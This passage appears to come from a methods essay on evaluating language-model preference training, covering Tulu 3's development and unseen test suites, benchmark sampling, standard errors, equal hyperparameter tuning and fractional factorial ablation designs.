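Researchers who repeatedly consult the same benchmarks tend to choose recipes that suit those benchmarks. *Tulu 3* therefore divides its tests into a development suite, which guided decisions about the recipe, and an unseen suite, which was used only to evaluate the results. For each skill, the table shows how adding DPO to the SFT model changes the score on one test from each suite. GPQA has difficult science questions, AGIEval has questions from standardized exams, and BigCodeBench has harder programming tasks than HumanEval. IFEval-OOD is like IFEval but has 52 new kinds of constraint, such as starting each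 word with the next letter of the alphabet.

| Development test / unseen test | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU / GPQA | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard / AGIEval | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| MATH / DeepMind Mathematics | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| HumanEval / BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| IFEval / IFEval-OOD | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
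| Average | +3.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

The average gain also appears on the unseen tests at both sizes, which is good evidence that DPO did more than fit the development suite. Results for individual skills are less consistent, and the two tests of a skill moved in the same direction in only four of the ten comparisons. Some of the differences are small, and the BigCodeBench subset has only 148 problems, so noise could explain several of the disagreements.

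In mathematics, a gain of around 10 points on MATH almost disappears on the unseen test. The team concluded that it had overfitted to MATH to some extent, and attributed this mainly to formatting. MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models kept using LaTeX on the unseen test, which interfered with their reasoning and with the program that extracted their answers. The unseen test may therefore understate what the models learned, while MATH overstates it.

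Held-out tests can also change which data seems important. When the team removed synthetic examples called persona data from supervised fine-tuning, the score on IFEval, a development test, fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but the score on the held-out IFEval-OOD went from 17.6 to 18.0. Removing the mathematics data lowered the score on MATH, another development test, by 8.0 points and on the held-out DeepMind Mathematics by 9.0. The persona data therefore seems more than twice as important as the mathematics data on the development tests, but only the mathematics data seems to matter on the held-out ones. These experiments concern supervised fine-tuning data, but the same check would work for preference data.

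Choosing checkpoints creates a similar problem. The team picked its final 8-billion-parameter model from several saved versions because it did best on MATH and IFEval, so its scores on both are probably a little too high. The unseen suite has no safety tests, so it can't show whether any changes in safety carry over to new tests.

### Benchmarks and base models as samples

PPO's average effect varies across the six categories with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the six categories were a random sample of skills, the 95 percent interval for PPO's average effect across skills in general would run from about −1.4 to 2.7 points. Detecting a true advantage of 0.7 points with 80 percent probability would take roughly 65 categories. Retraining with new seeds would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between skills.

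The categories aren't a random sample. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and found widespread problems in how the benchmarks defined and measured their subjects. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 27 percent of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, meaning their developers used whatever material was at hand, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. No formula can correct for a sample of convenient tests, but researchers can at least state which skills they want to generalize to before they see any results, and then choose tests that cover those skills.

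Random selection is also risky when the sample is small. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) evaluated AI agents on random subsets of tasks to save money. On average, the subsets ranked the agents much as the full benchmarks did. In the worst case, on a scientific programming benchmark, the rank correlation between the subset and the full benchmark was −0.19. Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty was safer, with a worst-case correlation of 0.56.

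Base models are a sample too. A rough formula for the standard error of a component's general effect is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{\tau_K^2}{K}+\frac{\tau_M^2}{M}+\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

for $K$ skills, $M$ base models and $N$ training runs split evenly between two levels. Here $\tau_K$ and $\tau_M$ are how much the true effect varies between skills and between base models, and $\sigma$ is how much the suite average varies when researchers repeat a run. Take $K=6$, $M=3$, $N=144$, $\tau_K=1.9$, $\tau_M=1$ and $\sigma=1$, where the last two are guesses. The standard error is then 0.98 points. Doubling the number of runs lowers it only to 0.97, while doubling the number of skills lowers it to 0.81.

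*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a guide for researchers who study how to select and configure algorithms, describes a trade-off between more benchmarks and more repetitions. The choice is easier in preference training, because running another benchmark on a finished model usually costs far less than training another model. Repeated seeds are still needed to estimate $\sigma$, but after a few, the money is better spent on more skills and more base models.

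### Equal tuning

A comparison also favors whichever recipe the researchers tuned more carefully. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and each one's scores vary across hyperparameter settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the researchers try eight settings for the first and two for the second, then keep the best of each, the first will score about 1.7 points higher on average, which is more than twice PPO's overall lead over DPO.

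Giving both algorithms the same number of trials removes this advantage, but giving them the same computing time is also fair. PPO took Ivison and colleagues so much longer than DPO that a developer with a fixed amount of computing time could try about eight DPO settings for every PPO setting. Equal trials show which algorithm is better when both are well tuned, but a developer deciding which one to use should compare them at equal computing time. Either way, the researchers should choose the settings with development tests and compare the results on unseen ones, so that lucky development scores don't affect the comparison.

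### Counting the runs

A modest factorial ablation of all four components, with two levels each, has 16 recipes. The two algorithms might be PPO and GRPO, since DPO has no reward model or training prompts to vary. With three base models and three seeds, the study needs $16\times3\times3=144$ runs. Trying four hyperparameter settings for every recipe on each base model adds $16\times3\times4=192$, for a total of 336. At three days per run, that is about 1,000 days on the hardware that Ivison and colleagues used for PPO. Models of 1 or 2 billion parameters would need far less compute, but the results might not apply to larger ones.

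A fractional factorial design, like the earlier example with eight of 16 combinations, would halve the cost. Code the two levels of each component as −1 and +1, and keep the recipes in which

$$x_{\text{data}}\,x_{\text{algorithm}}\,x_{\text{reward}}\,x_{\text{prompts}}=+1$$

Eight recipes remain, and the total falls to 168 runs. But in every remaining recipe, $x_{\text{data}}\,x_{\text{algorithm}}$ equals $x_{\text{reward}}\,x_{\text{prompts}}$, so the study can estimate only the sum of the interaction between data and algorithm and the interaction between reward model and prompts. The other two-way interactions are paired in the same way. Each main effect can be estimated only together with a three-way interaction, which researchers usually assume to be small.

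Ivison and colleagues' experiment with eight PPO models shows how much this confounding can matter. The models differed in only three components. Testing half the combinations would have left four models, with each main effect confounded with a two-way interaction. Across all eight models, a larger reward model raised the coding score by an average of 0.15 points. One set of four would have shown a loss of 1.2 points, and the other a gain of 1.5.

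The difference comes from the interaction between the reward model's data and the prompts, which is −1.35 points on coding. A researcher who trained only four of the models couldn't detect it. With four components, this error would need a three-way interaction, so the half-size design is much safer for main effects. Researchers can run that half first and train the other eight recipes only if one of the paired interactions is large. If they stop at the first half, they can tell which components matter on average, but not whether a better dataset would change the choice of algorithm.
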